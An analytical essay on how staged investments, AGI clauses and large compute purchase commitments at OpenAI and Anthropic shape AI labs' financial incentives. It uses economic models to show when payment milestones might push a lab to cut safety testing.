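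OpenAI then tried to raise private money to fund itself until the listing. In September it sought $30bn at a valuation of at least $1.4tn. By late October the target valuation had fallen to $1.25tn, and investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue were expected to lead the round, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). Less than a week later the amount sought had fallen to about $20bn because some investors had reduced their commitments during a sell-off in AI shares, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026).

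The round was still open on 1 December. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

Amazon's early payment made this delay easier for OpenAI. If the last $21.3bn had still depended on a listing, postponing the listing to 2027 could have delayed that money too, at a time when other investors were pulling back. Once it had the money, OpenAI could wait for a better price or a calmer public mood. This is weak evidence that listing conditions push labs to list sooner, because OpenAI was reportedly considering the delay in June, before Amazon had finished paying, and might well have waited anyway.

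### Microsoft and the AGI clause

OpenAI's 2019 agreement with Microsoft contained the best-known condition on technical achievement. Microsoft invested $1bn and received rights only to OpenAI technology short of AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built it. Under this AGI clause, Microsoft would then keep its rights to existing products but have none to later systems.

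The clause was partly a safeguard, because if OpenAI built something powerful enough to change the world economy, the nonprofit could decide how to use it without having to satisfy its largest commercial partner, Microsoft. But OpenAI judged whether AGI existed, and declaring that it did would also have freed the company from sharing its most valuable technology. OpenAI therefore had a large financial interest in declaring AGI, and Microsoft had an equally large interest in disputing the declaration.

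The companies later added a financial test. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would be considered to have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100bn. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year at the time, so the test gave Microsoft years of security. Microsoft reportedly also had to agree that OpenAI had passed the test.

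A court can apply a profit test more easily than a comparison with human workers, but the test measures earnings, not how capable the system is. A very capable system could fail if competition kept prices low, and a less capable one could pass if it were extremely popular. The profit test also weakened the clause as a safeguard, because the nonprofit's freedom from Microsoft would have depended on OpenAI showing it could earn enormous profits, which it could most easily do by selling its technology widely first.

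In October 2025, as part of the agreement that allowed OpenAI to restructure, the companies gave the decision to outsiders. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The consequences also became milder:

- Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, subject to safety guardrails that the companies did not spell out.
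- Its access to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
- Its share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly 20%, would continue until the panel verified AGI.

The revenue share still gave OpenAI a strong reason to seek the panel's approval. If OpenAI had revenue of $50bn in a year, a 20% share would cost it $10bn. The companies had not made public who was on the panel or how they would choose its members, so it's hard to judge how independent the panel would have been with that much money at stake.

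The April 2026 renegotiation, which also cleared the way for Amazon, removed this incentive. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of technical progress, so declaring AGI no longer reduces these payments. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, though other companies can now receive one too.

This is probably an improvement if the main worry was a premature or self-interested declaration, but a loss for anyone who valued the clause's original purpose. In 2019, the clause was meant to end Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's technology at the point where OpenAI thought the technology would become most powerful. The claim now continues past that point until a fixed date. OpenAI never used the clause, which may have mattered in practice mainly as a bargaining chip in the negotiations of 2025 and 2026.

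### Who decides, and what each condition rewards

| Condition | At stake | Who decides | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form, October 2024 round | $6.6bn that investors could reclaim | OpenAI, with consent from Microsoft and two attorneys general | Restructuring within two years |
| Legal form, SoftBank | $20bn | The same parties | Restructuring by the end of 2025 |
| Listing, Amazon | $35bn | OpenAI, if regulators and the market allow it | Listing by the end of 2028 |
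| Mandatory Funding Event, Amazon | The same $35bn | OpenAI gives notice, but the test is secret | Unknown, reportedly AGI |
| AGI clause, 2019 | Microsoft's access to later technology | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Declaring AGI |
| Profit test, 2023 | Microsoft's rights under the AGI clause | Reportedly OpenAI, with Microsoft's agreement | Being able to earn about $100bn |
| Expert panel, October 2025 | Revenue share and access to research | Independent experts, after OpenAI declares AGI | Convincing the panel |

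Neither side can gain much by disputing whether a condition on legal form or listing has been met, because anyone can look up whether a company has restructured or its shares are trading. Disputes happen earlier, among the people whose permission the lab needs to make these changes.

These conditions also put little direct pressure on research. OpenAI could not meet SoftBank's condition by releasing a model early or cutting a safety test short. A listing condition puts more direct pressure on research, because a company preparing to sell shares wants to show buyers impressive products and growing revenue. A condition on legal form is risky because it changes who can stop a release, and the change remains after the lab has spent the money. The attorneys general limited that risk at OpenAI by insisting that the nonprofit keep control.

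AGI conditions concern research directly, but none of the publicly known AGI definitions in these deals required the system to be safe. A lab could in principle have met them with a model it did not know how to control.

Because people can disagree about whether a system is AGI, who decides matters more for this condition than for any of the others. Microsoft's contracts first left the decision to OpenAI's board, then used a profit test, and later a panel of experts. Under Amazon's letter, OpenAI gives notice that it has reached the secret milestone, and the public text names no expert to check this. If that milestone was AGI and Amazon had disputed that OpenAI had reached it, the case would have gone to a judge in Delaware.

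## Chip and cloud purchases that come with the money

Google, Amazon and Microsoft own part of Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to buy at least $276.2bn of computing from them, several times what they have invested in it. These purchases will probably influence Anthropic's choices for longer than the funding conditions will. Google's and Amazon's conditional offers lapse by the end of 2030, but the purchase contracts run until 2033 and 2036. Anthropic has to pay for the computing whether or not it has enough customers.

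Anthropic could delay a new model by six months and still pay these bills, but several years of slow growth would be much harder to survive.

### How an investor's cash comes back

Amazon's dealings with Anthropic in 2026 are a good example, because both sides of the exchange are public.

1. Amazon paid $10bn for Anthropic shares in the second quarter.
2. Anthropic agreed to buy at least $110.0bn of cloud capacity from Amazon over ten years, or $11bn a year on average. At that rate, Amazon's $10bn covers about eleven months of purchases.
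3. Amazon records the payments as cloud revenue when it delivers the capacity. Until then it counts them in its backlog, meaning orders that customers have signed but Amazon has not yet fulfilled. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that Anthropic's promise equals about 19% of the cloud division's $578bn backlog.
4. Anthropic uses the capacity to train and run Claude. It sells some of that service through Amazon's cloud and pays Amazon a fee on those sales.
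5. If Anthropic grows, new investors pay more for its shares, and Amazon's stake gains value. Amazon booked a $16.8bn gain on Anthropic in the first quarter alone, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*.

Critics call this circular financing. They worry that a supplier can create demand for its own products by giving a customer the money to buy them, which makes both companies look financially healthier than they are.

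The criticism is only partly right about Anthropic. Amazon's investment would cover the first year of purchases, and Anthropic's customers would have to pay for most of the other nine years. Amazon must also spend money on chips, buildings and electricity before it can deliver anything, so much of the cash that returns to it is not profit.

OpenAI's deal with Amazon is more circular. GeekWire reports that Amazon promised to invest up to $50bn, $35bn of it conditional, and that OpenAI expanded its existing cloud contract with Amazon by $100bn over eight years. Amazon had paid the full $50bn by the end of July. That could cover the first four years of the expansion, which averages $12.5bn a year.

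An investor can also profit from a lab's spending without a purchase contract of its own, as Nvidia can with Anthropic. Nvidia promised Anthropic up to $10bn but doesn't sell it much computing directly. Cloud companies buy Nvidia's chips and rent them to Anthropic, and Rijo counts up to about $206bn of Anthropic's capacity deals that rely on those chips.

Unlike an ordinary shareholder, an investor that also sells computing can profit when a lab uses more chips, even if the lab earns little from them. This gives the investor a reason to favour larger training runs and more customers, though its stake in the lab would lose value if the lab spent so much that it failed.

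### What Anthropic has to buy, and when it can stop

A minimum purchase commitment is a promise to pay a supplier at least a fixed sum, no matter how much capacity the buyer uses. The amended prospectus of November 2026 gives these terms for the three clouds. SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of SpaceX, rents capacity to Anthropic on easier terms.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
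| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the problem |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for any block of capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

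Google's and Amazon's contracts include a true-up, which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. For example, if it used only $90bn of Amazon's capacity, it would generally owe Amazon another $20bn. Zinner notes that some adjustments and exceptions apply.

The amounts are still growing. Google's minimum was $114.5bn in the first public version of the prospectus and rose by almost $7bn in the version filed a week later. Anthropic has also agreed to buy more capacity on Google-designed chips between 2028 and 2031, and expects this to cost $125bn to $150bn. It left this estimate out of its table of obligations because the cost depends on how much capacity suppliers deliver and on what terms.

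SpaceXAI's contracts are the main exception to these long commitments. Once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1bn a month. That is $37bn a year, more than its average yearly minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. Anthropic could therefore cut its spending sharply in 2027 if sales fell short.

But SpaceXAI can cancel too, which would give Anthropic three months to replace a large amount of computing. Flexible capacity also tends to cost more, like the short-term computing behind Anthropic's third-quarter loss.

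Anthropic may also be able to avoid some of its other obligations. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) puts the total at $895.4bn in early November, including about $213.8bn from arrangements that could be terminated or would begin only if certain conditions were met. Anthropic could not easily get out of the remaining amount, roughly $680bn.

### Broadcom's $42bn of notes

Broadcom helps Google design its AI chips and leases equipment containing them to Anthropic. Under an agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, Broadcom will accept up to $42bn of the rent in convertible notes instead of cash. Rijo found that Anthropic can use the notes only to pay this rent, not to raise cash.

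Suppose an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom $1bn in rent for a quarter. Anthropic could give Broadcom a $1bn note, normally at 9% interest. Broadcom would add the interest to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it in cash, so the debt would reach about $1.09bn after a year and $1.56bn after five years if it stayed unpaid. If Anthropic issued the note while in breach of the agreement, the rate would be 13%, and the debt would reach about $1.90bn after five years.

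Broadcom could supply the equipment, lend Anthropic the money to lease it and, if the notes convert, own part of Anthropic. Anthropic warned of "potential conflicts of interest" in this arrangement, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report. Broadcom's decisions on prices and hardware could affect how much computing power Anthropic can get.

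The notes would cover about a third of the $125.2bn lease commitment that KSL reported at the start of October. By the end of the month, Rijo put the Broadcom leases at $161.2bn, which lowers the share to about a quarter.

Anthropic probably has little reason to use the notes now, because it has far more than $42bn in cash and lenders have charged 5.75% on other debt that Broadcom backs. The notes look more like insurance against a cash shortage. But they may not help much in a severe crisis, because if Anthropic defaulted on certain payments or duties, much of its lease debt could fall due at once and it might lose access to some of the notes at the same time.

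Broadcom has also arranged for banks to pay for equipment. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new company that will borrow money, buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment, and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom is paid when it sells the equipment, and Anthropic's rent repays the lenders over the following years. Broadcom has promised to support the equipment's resale value up to the amount of the loans that rank first for repayment.

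These lenders matter because they are neither investors nor suppliers. Amazon might accept a late payment from Anthropic to protect the value of its shares, but a bank that owns no shares has less reason to do so.

### Shares in exchange for gigawatts

Other investments have tied shares directly to how much computing equipment comes into service, usually measured by the electrical power it needs, in gigawatts. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Amazon's remaining $15bn for Anthropic works similarly.

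In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent, a usually non-binding statement of plans. OpenAI would deploy at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100bn in OpenAI in stages as each gigawatt came into service, or up to $10bn per gigawatt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had estimated that a gigawatt of data centres brought Nvidia about $35bn in sales, so Nvidia would in effect have returned more than a quarter of the price in exchange for OpenAI shares.

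The two companies never signed a final contract for the full amount of this plan. Nvidia instead committed $30bn to OpenAI's funding round in February 2026, reportedly without deployment milestones. Huang said in March that the $100bn investment would probably not happen. OpenAI lost the prospect of another $70bn but no longer had to bring data centres into service to receive Nvidia's money.

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in this kind of chip, made a deal in October 2025 that works in the opposite direction. OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD's chips, and AMD gave it warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. It earns these rights in stages as it deploys the chips, provided AMD's share price also reaches certain targets. The target for the last stage is $600, which would make all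 160 million shares worth $96bn.

The warrants work like a discount that grows if AMD does well. OpenAI could sell the shares to help pay for the chips, and AMD gets no stake in OpenAI or influence over its board. OpenAI still has an incentive to install a lot of hardware, because it earns the full discount only at six gigawatts. In its 2026 deal with Anthropic, AMD follows the more usual pattern of buying the lab's shares, up to $5bn, as AMD's chips come into use.

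Microsoft and Nvidia linked their investments in Anthropic to purchases more loosely, and neither publicly tied its payments to specific amounts of deployed power. In November 2025, Microsoft promised up to $5bn and Nvidia up to $10bn, and Anthropic committed to buy $30bn of Microsoft's cloud capacity. Some of the two companies' money arrived in Anthropic's February 2026 round, about nine months before the minimum purchases from Microsoft began, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

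The minimum for Microsoft has since reached $44.9bn, about nine times Microsoft's promised investment. For Amazon, which has invested $18bn in Anthropic, the ratio is about six.

These deals reward a lab for installing chips, and none directly rewards it for releasing a model early. The pressure to release products comes later, when the lab needs revenue from customers to pay for the chips.

### A six-month hold on a new model

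Sean makes a rough estimate of this pressure by spreading each cloud minimum evenly over its term. This gives about $16.5bn a year for Google, $11.0bn for Amazon and $6.7bn for Microsoft, or roughly $34bn in total. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0bn is $68bn when annualized, so the three minimums would take about half of it.

Now suppose Anthropic finishes a new model but holds it back for six months of extra safety testing, while continuing to sell its existing models. The three minimums cost about $17bn over that time whatever Anthropic decides. Revenue depends on how customers react, and the example uses two assumptions:

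- **Flat sales.** Customers keep buying the existing models at the third-quarter rate, but sales stop growing.
- **Falling sales.** Customers move to rivals with better models, and sales fall by 20% in each of the two quarters.

For comparison, the first row of the table assumes that Anthropic releases the model on time and sales grow by 20% a quarter, less than half the latest growth rate.

| | Revenue over six months | Share taken by the three minimums |
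|---|---|---|
| Release on time, growing sales | $44.8bn | 38% |
| Six-month hold, flat sales | $33.9bn | 51% |
| Six-month hold, falling sales | $24.4bn | 70% |

The hold costs Anthropic about $11bn in revenue under the first assumption and $20bn under the second. The minimums stay the same, so Anthropic cannot recover much of this loss by renting fewer chips. But even $20bn is less than a sixth of the $131.9bn in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held at the end of September, before its listing brought in more.

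The second assumption may be too pessimistic. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to models that had become weaker relative to the competition, and revenue still rose by 47%. But Anthropic was still releasing models then, and a lab that had announced a six-month hold might lose customers faster. Its revenue would also start from a lower level when the hold ended, so the loss could continue for some time afterwards.

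### Where even spreading misleads

The biggest problem with the example is that it leaves out most of Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, since the three minimums make up less than a third of them. In total, Anthropic owes $70.7bn in the twelve months after September 2026, or about $35bn in six months. If sales stayed flat, revenue during the hold would fall slightly short of that $35bn before Anthropic had paid any staff. If sales fell, the shortfall would be about $11bn.

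The bills also rise over time. EconoTimes gives a total of $451.6bn through the end of 2030. The first year accounts for $70.7bn of that, which leaves $381bn for the next three and a quarter years, or about $117bn a year. A hold in 2029 could therefore be much harder to afford than one in 2026, unless revenue had grown as well.

Some errors are in the opposite direction. Anthropic pays for capacity as suppliers deliver it, and deliveries are often late. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving late. The true-ups may also be more flexible than equal monthly bills. If Google and Amazon compare spending with the minimum over several years, Anthropic could use less capacity during a hold and make up for it later.

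### Do these bills force Anthropic to grow?

Anthropic's prospectus supports the view that they do. The company writes that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects its growth rate to decline. Kahn reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage, many of whom can leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8bn of future revenue under contract, a little over 1% of what it has since committed to spend.

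The figures support the prospectus's warning, though prospectuses tend to describe risks in strong terms, partly to protect the company from lawsuits. Spending on computing and infrastructure was about 58% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. For $117bn a year of obligations to take up the same share, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $200bn, three times its third-quarter rate. Cancelling the SpaceXAI contracts would lower the revenue needed, and new contracts would raise it.

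The case for the commitments is that Anthropic needed the capacity and had few better ways to get it. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes how Anthropic scrambled for computing after unexpected demand for its coding and office products. Anthropic said in its May funding announcement, which the Singaporean investor GIC also published, that the deals would help it expand at the pace customers needed. Without long contracts, it would have had to buy more of the expensive short-term capacity or turn customers away.

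Revenue has also grown much faster than most people would have thought prudent to assume. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4bn in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, the three cloud minimums would have cost about six times its annual revenue, compared with half of its annual revenue one year later. Computing and infrastructure costs fell from about twice revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026. That share rose slightly in the third quarter, when computing costs grew by 77% and revenue by 47%.

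More capacity could also help safety research. Anthropic manages its computing as "a single, fungible pool", according to Rijo, so it can generally move capacity between uses. During a hold on a new model, Anthropic could run safety tests on chips that customers no longer needed, at little extra cost because it would be paying for them anyway. When chips are scarce, the same flexibility makes safety research more expensive, because every chip it uses could be earning money from a customer. Long contracts therefore help safety research mainly if they leave Anthropic with spare capacity and its managers choose to use it for that research.

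The commitments probably push Anthropic to grow over years rather than weeks. They give it little financial reason to skip a month of testing, since it has ample cash and a month's delay would cost it a small part of its revenue. But they make it very costly to stop growing for several years or to keep its most profitable models off the market indefinitely. OpenAI is in a similar position. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts computing deals as of September at $750bn for OpenAI and $517bn for Anthropic. A long slowdown across the industry would leave both companies with bills they had expected to cover through growth.

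If growth slowed, Anthropic's suppliers might accept smaller payments, but some could afford to give up more than others. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic's average yearly commitment to each supplier equals about 1.5% of Amazon's revenue, 39% of Broadcom's and 63% of SpaceX's. Amazon also held a stake in Anthropic worth more than twice the $110bn it is due to receive, which would give it a strong reason to renegotiate before the bills ruined Anthropic. Broadcom would find it much harder to give up the money, and the banks that financed its chips would still expect Anthropic's rent.

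## How a payment condition can change what a lab works on

Economists have studied conditional pay mostly in ordinary jobs and young companies. Their models give a reason to expect that a revenue condition will draw work away from safety, but only if the lab needs the money and is close enough to the target for its choices to affect whether it gets there. A lab with plenty of cash, or with sales far above the target, should behave much as it would without the condition.

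### Why investors pay in stages

Investors pay in stages mainly so that they can stop paying. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) gives the example of a start-up that needs $11m and has a 1% chance of being worth $1bn. Its expected value is $10m, so an investor who pays everything at once loses $1m on average.

Now suppose the investor can first pay for an experiment, which has a 10% chance of a good result. After a good result the start-up has a 10% chance of success, and after a bad one it has none. The overall chance of success is still 1%, but the investor can keep the $11m if the result is bad. If the result is good, the investor pays $11m for a start-up worth $100m on average, a gain of $89m. A 10% chance of that gain is worth $8.9m, so the investor should pay for any experiment that costs less than that.

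A milestone serves as an experiment, and it is useful only if it distinguishes good prospects from bad ones. A revenue target can show an investor whether customers want a lab's models, but it shows very little about whether the lab can control those models.

Paying out an investment in stages limits how long a company can keep spending on a failing project. Fluck, Garrison and Myers (2005), in *Venture Capital Contracting and Syndication*, point out that founders are usually happy to keep investing other people's money while any chance of success remains. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, treats staging as a way to monitor companies that outsiders find hard to judge.

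But a founder who knows that the investor may stop paying has a reason to make the company look better than it is. Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, call this window dressing. They propose giving the investor a security that it can choose to convert into shares. Flattering results then make the investor more likely to convert, which leaves the founder with less of the company. Amazon's notes in Anthropic would not work this way, because they convert automatically. Yung (2019), in *Entrepreneurial manipulation with staged financing*, finds that paying in stages can lead to either more or less manipulation than paying everything at the start.

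The effect on a lab's work also depends on whether the investor names the target in advance. *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts* (Bienz and Hirsch, 2005) distinguishes contracts with agreed milestones from contracts that leave each new payment to a new negotiation. A lab with an agreed milestone is better protected if the investor changes its mind, but it also knows exactly which number it must reach to get the money. A lab that must negotiate again has to look attractive in general, which might include looking careful.

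### When pay depends on only part of the job

Teachers who are paid according to test scores may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses this example to introduce a model of jobs with several tasks. Similarly, a lab with a revenue condition may spend less time on safety research, because much of it doesn't contribute to sales.

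In the simplest version, a worker divides effort between measured work, t₁, and unmeasured work, t₂. The employer sees only x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error, and pays

w = αx + β

Here β is a fixed wage and α is the extra pay for each unit of measured output. Effort costs the worker C(t₁ + t₂), which depends only on the total. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy some work, so the cost starts to rise only after the total passes a certain level. The worker then chooses t₁ and t₂ to make this as large as possible:

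αt₁ + β − C(t₁ + t₂)

Moving an hour from unmeasured to measured work leaves the cost unchanged and raises expected pay by α. So if α is even slightly above zero, the worker does only measured work, adding hours until the pay for one more equals its cost, or α = C′(t₁).

If α is zero, the worker still does as much work as is enjoyable and doesn't mind how it is divided between the tasks, so the employer can ask for both. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that when the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract of this type pays a fixed wage. For example, they say homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time, because the builder might earn it through careless work that the homeowner can't easily detect.

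Unmeasured work falls to zero only because an hour of either task costs the same. More generally, the cost is C(t₁, t₂), and each extra unit of measured work (here, revenue work) displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of unmeasured work (here, safety work). C₁₂ is how much harder one more unit of safety work becomes when the lab does more revenue work, for example because both need the same engineers. C₂₂ is how much harder that unit becomes when the lab does more safety work. If the ratio is 0.5, ten more units of revenue work displace five units of safety work. If revenue work makes safety work easier, C₁₂ is negative and a revenue incentive increases both.

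Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out how strong the incentive should be:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's benefits from one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, respectively. The denominator allows for the worker's dislike of risk, r, and the size of the measurement error, σ². C₁₁ is how quickly measured work gets harder as the worker does more of it.

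For an investor in a lab, the most important term is probably B₂, the value placed on an extra unit of safety work. If there is no risk, so that the denominator equals 1, and if B₁ is 1 and the displacement ratio is 0.5, someone with a B₂ of 1.6 would choose an α of 0.2, while someone with a B₂ of 0.4 would choose 0.8. An investor would bear only a small part of the harm that a dangerous model might do to the public, so it would probably choose a stronger revenue incentive than the public would want.

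Google's money goes to Anthropic rather than to its safety researchers, so a revenue condition can affect their work only if managers respond by changing budgets, deadlines or access to chips. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks to different people, with strong incentives only for those whose work is easy to measure. Having its own staff and computing budget might partly protect a safety team in this way, at least until managers revise the budget.

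### Why pressure peaks near the target

The contract in the multitask model pays the same amount for each extra unit of output. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that under such a contract the worker's effort stays constant, regardless of how the work has gone so far. Under a milestone, the lab instead gets nothing for revenue below the target, the whole tranche for reaching it, and nothing more for exceeding it.

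Suppose a lab must have $30bn of trailing revenue on the day of the test. Assume its forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $2bn, so the result will fall within $2bn of the forecast about two-thirds of the time. The chance of passing is then Φ((R − 30)/2), where R is forecast revenue in billions of dollars and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The lab can add $1bn to its trailing revenue by releasing a model sooner.

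| Forecast without the early release | Chance of passing | Chance with an extra $1bn | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24bn | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5 |
| $27bn | 6.7% | 15.9% | 9.2 |
| $29.5bn | 40.1% | 59.9% | 19.7 |
| $33bn | 93.3% | 97.7% | 4.4 |
| $36bn | 99.9% | almost 100% | 0.1 |

An early release helps most when the forecast is $29.5bn, because the extra $1bn raises the forecast from just below the target to just above it. The lab gains almost nothing at $36bn and very little at $24bn, where it will almost certainly miss the target whatever it does.

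The peak becomes sharper as the test approaches, because the lab can forecast its revenue more accurately. With a standard deviation of $0.5bn, the same early release would raise the chance of passing by 68 percentage points for a lab forecasting $29.5bn.

There is some experimental evidence that people take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants played a game where safe development moved a player forward one step and unsafe development moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also increased a player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead.

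This evidence is fairly weak. The researchers had planned to test whether players' choices depended on the level of risk or on their attitudes to risk, and found no significant effect of either. They looked at race position afterwards, in data on 338 participants, and its effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The game had no fixed target, so it can't show whether players stop taking risks when a target is out of reach.

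### What a tranche is worth to the lab

A lab that misses a $10bn tranche keeps the shares it would have sold for it, so its loss is the extra cost of raising the money elsewhere, not the full $10bn. That cost is small if other investors would pay the same price for the shares. If nobody will provide the money, the loss is the harm to the lab from going without it.

Suppose the tranche would give the investor shares worth $10bn. If the lab could raise $10bn elsewhere only by selling shares worth $14bn, the tranche is worth $4bn to the lab's existing owners. If the lab could sell shares elsewhere at full price and pay $100m in fees, the tranche is worth $100m to them. If the contract fixed an old, low share price, the lab might do better to sell to someone else instead of using the tranche.

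The price of replacement money depends heavily on who else is willing to invest. Fluck and her co-authors model a start-up that raises money twice. When the first investor is the only possible source of later money, it can demand a large share of the company, which makes the founder work less hard. In many of their calculations, this does enough harm that both sides would do better if the investor paid everything at the start. When new investors compete to provide the later money, paying in stages works better than paying everything at the start.

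Missing a milestone could itself raise the cost of replacement funding. Fluck and colleagues note that when an existing investor refuses to continue, other investors take this as a bad sign and will probably stay away too. Keeping the target secret may reduce this effect, since outsiders might not learn that the lab missed it.

The cost of replacing a withheld tranche can also rise for every lab at once. In their work on financing risk, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that very novel technologies may need "hot" financial markets to get through their early years. A start-up can protect itself by raising more money at the beginning, but the investor then gives up some of its option to stop funding the company. A tranche matters less to a lab that has already raised a great deal, so the investor has less power over that lab.

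### A two-month delay, with and without cash

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) observes that existing safety frameworks cover whether to release a model but not when. In the paper's model, a lab chooses its release schedule by weighing the benefit of giving defenders access before attackers against what it loses by waiting. A payment condition can add to that loss.

A hypothetical lab has finished a model and could spend two more months testing it. The model would bring in $500m a month, so the delay would reduce revenue by $1bn and profit by $500m. Both release dates fall before the revenue test, which has the same $30bn target and $2bn standard deviation as before.

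The lab thinks more testing would reduce the chance of a serious accident from 6% to 2%. Such an accident would cost it $20bn in lost customers, lawsuits and repairs, so the testing is worth $800m to the lab (4% of $20bn).

| | Cash-poor, near the target | Cash-rich, well past the target |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast revenue if released on time | $30.5bn | $37bn |
| Forecast revenue if delayed | $29.5bn | $36bn |
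| Fall in the chance of passing | 19.7 points | 0.1 points |
| Extra cost of replacing the tranche | $4bn | $100m |
| Expected cost of the delay through the tranche | $790m | About $100,000 |
| Lost profit from the delay | $500m | $500m |
| Total cost of the delay | $1.29bn | $500m |
| Value of the testing to the lab | $800m | $800m |
| Choice that is better for the lab financially | Release now | Test for two months |

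The cash-poor lab would also have delayed with no tranche at stake, because the testing is worth more than the lost profit. The payment condition changes its decision, as it would whenever replacing the tranche cost more than about $1.5bn.

The loss from a delay depends on how close the lab is to the target as well as how short of cash it is. If the cash-poor lab were as far past the target as the cash-rich one, the delay would cost it only about $4m through the tranche. A cash-rich lab close to the target would lose about $20m. Anthropic today is much more like the cash-rich lab, since it holds far more than the remaining $10bn from Google and has exceeded its revenue targets in the past.

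The contract's rules on missed targets could matter as much as the target. Suppose the cash-poor lab could retake the test three months later and was sure to pass. It would need only a three-month loan of $10bn, which would cost $300m at an interest rate of 12% a year. The tranche-related part of the delay's expected cost would fall from $790m to about $60m, and the lab would again do better to finish its tests. Google's right to defer some of its money might have a similar effect.

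The lab may have other ways to reach the target, such as offering discounts to get customers to use more before the test date. This would also be window dressing, but it would do less harm to safety than releasing an untested model.

### Would labs protect safety anyway?

Many people who run and work at AI labs care about safety for its own sake. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this kind of motivation by assuming that teachers will teach some higher-order thinking even without extra pay for it. Anthropic's directors also have a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and with its public purpose, which Anthropic describes as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

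A lab that cares about safety will still do less safety work if a payment condition makes growth work more valuable, though it won't stop safety work entirely. Suppose a lab has 100 units of staff time to divide between growth and safety work. Each unit of growth work is worth 1 to the lab, and s units of safety work are worth 30 × ln(s), so each additional unit of safety work is worth less than the one before. The lab would choose 30 units of safety work. If a payment condition raised the value of each unit of growth work to 1.5, the lab would choose 20.

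Founders who think the world is safer with their lab among the leaders may see a missed tranche as a threat to safety as well as to profit, so they might rush for the sake of their mission. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that its business will lose to rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI. Someone who believed that could sincerely choose speed over a particular safety project.

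Labs also know that accidents are bad for business. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The example above already counts the lab's own losses from an accident, which are large enough to make the cash-rich lab wait.

But a lab can't lose more than it has. If the accident also did $200bn of damage to other people, two months of testing would be worth another $8bn to them, but the lab would have no financial reason to count that benefit unless it expected to pay compensation. A lab close to failure would have even less reason to wait. If it had only $10bn left to lose, it would value the testing at $400m at most, less than the profit it would give up by waiting.

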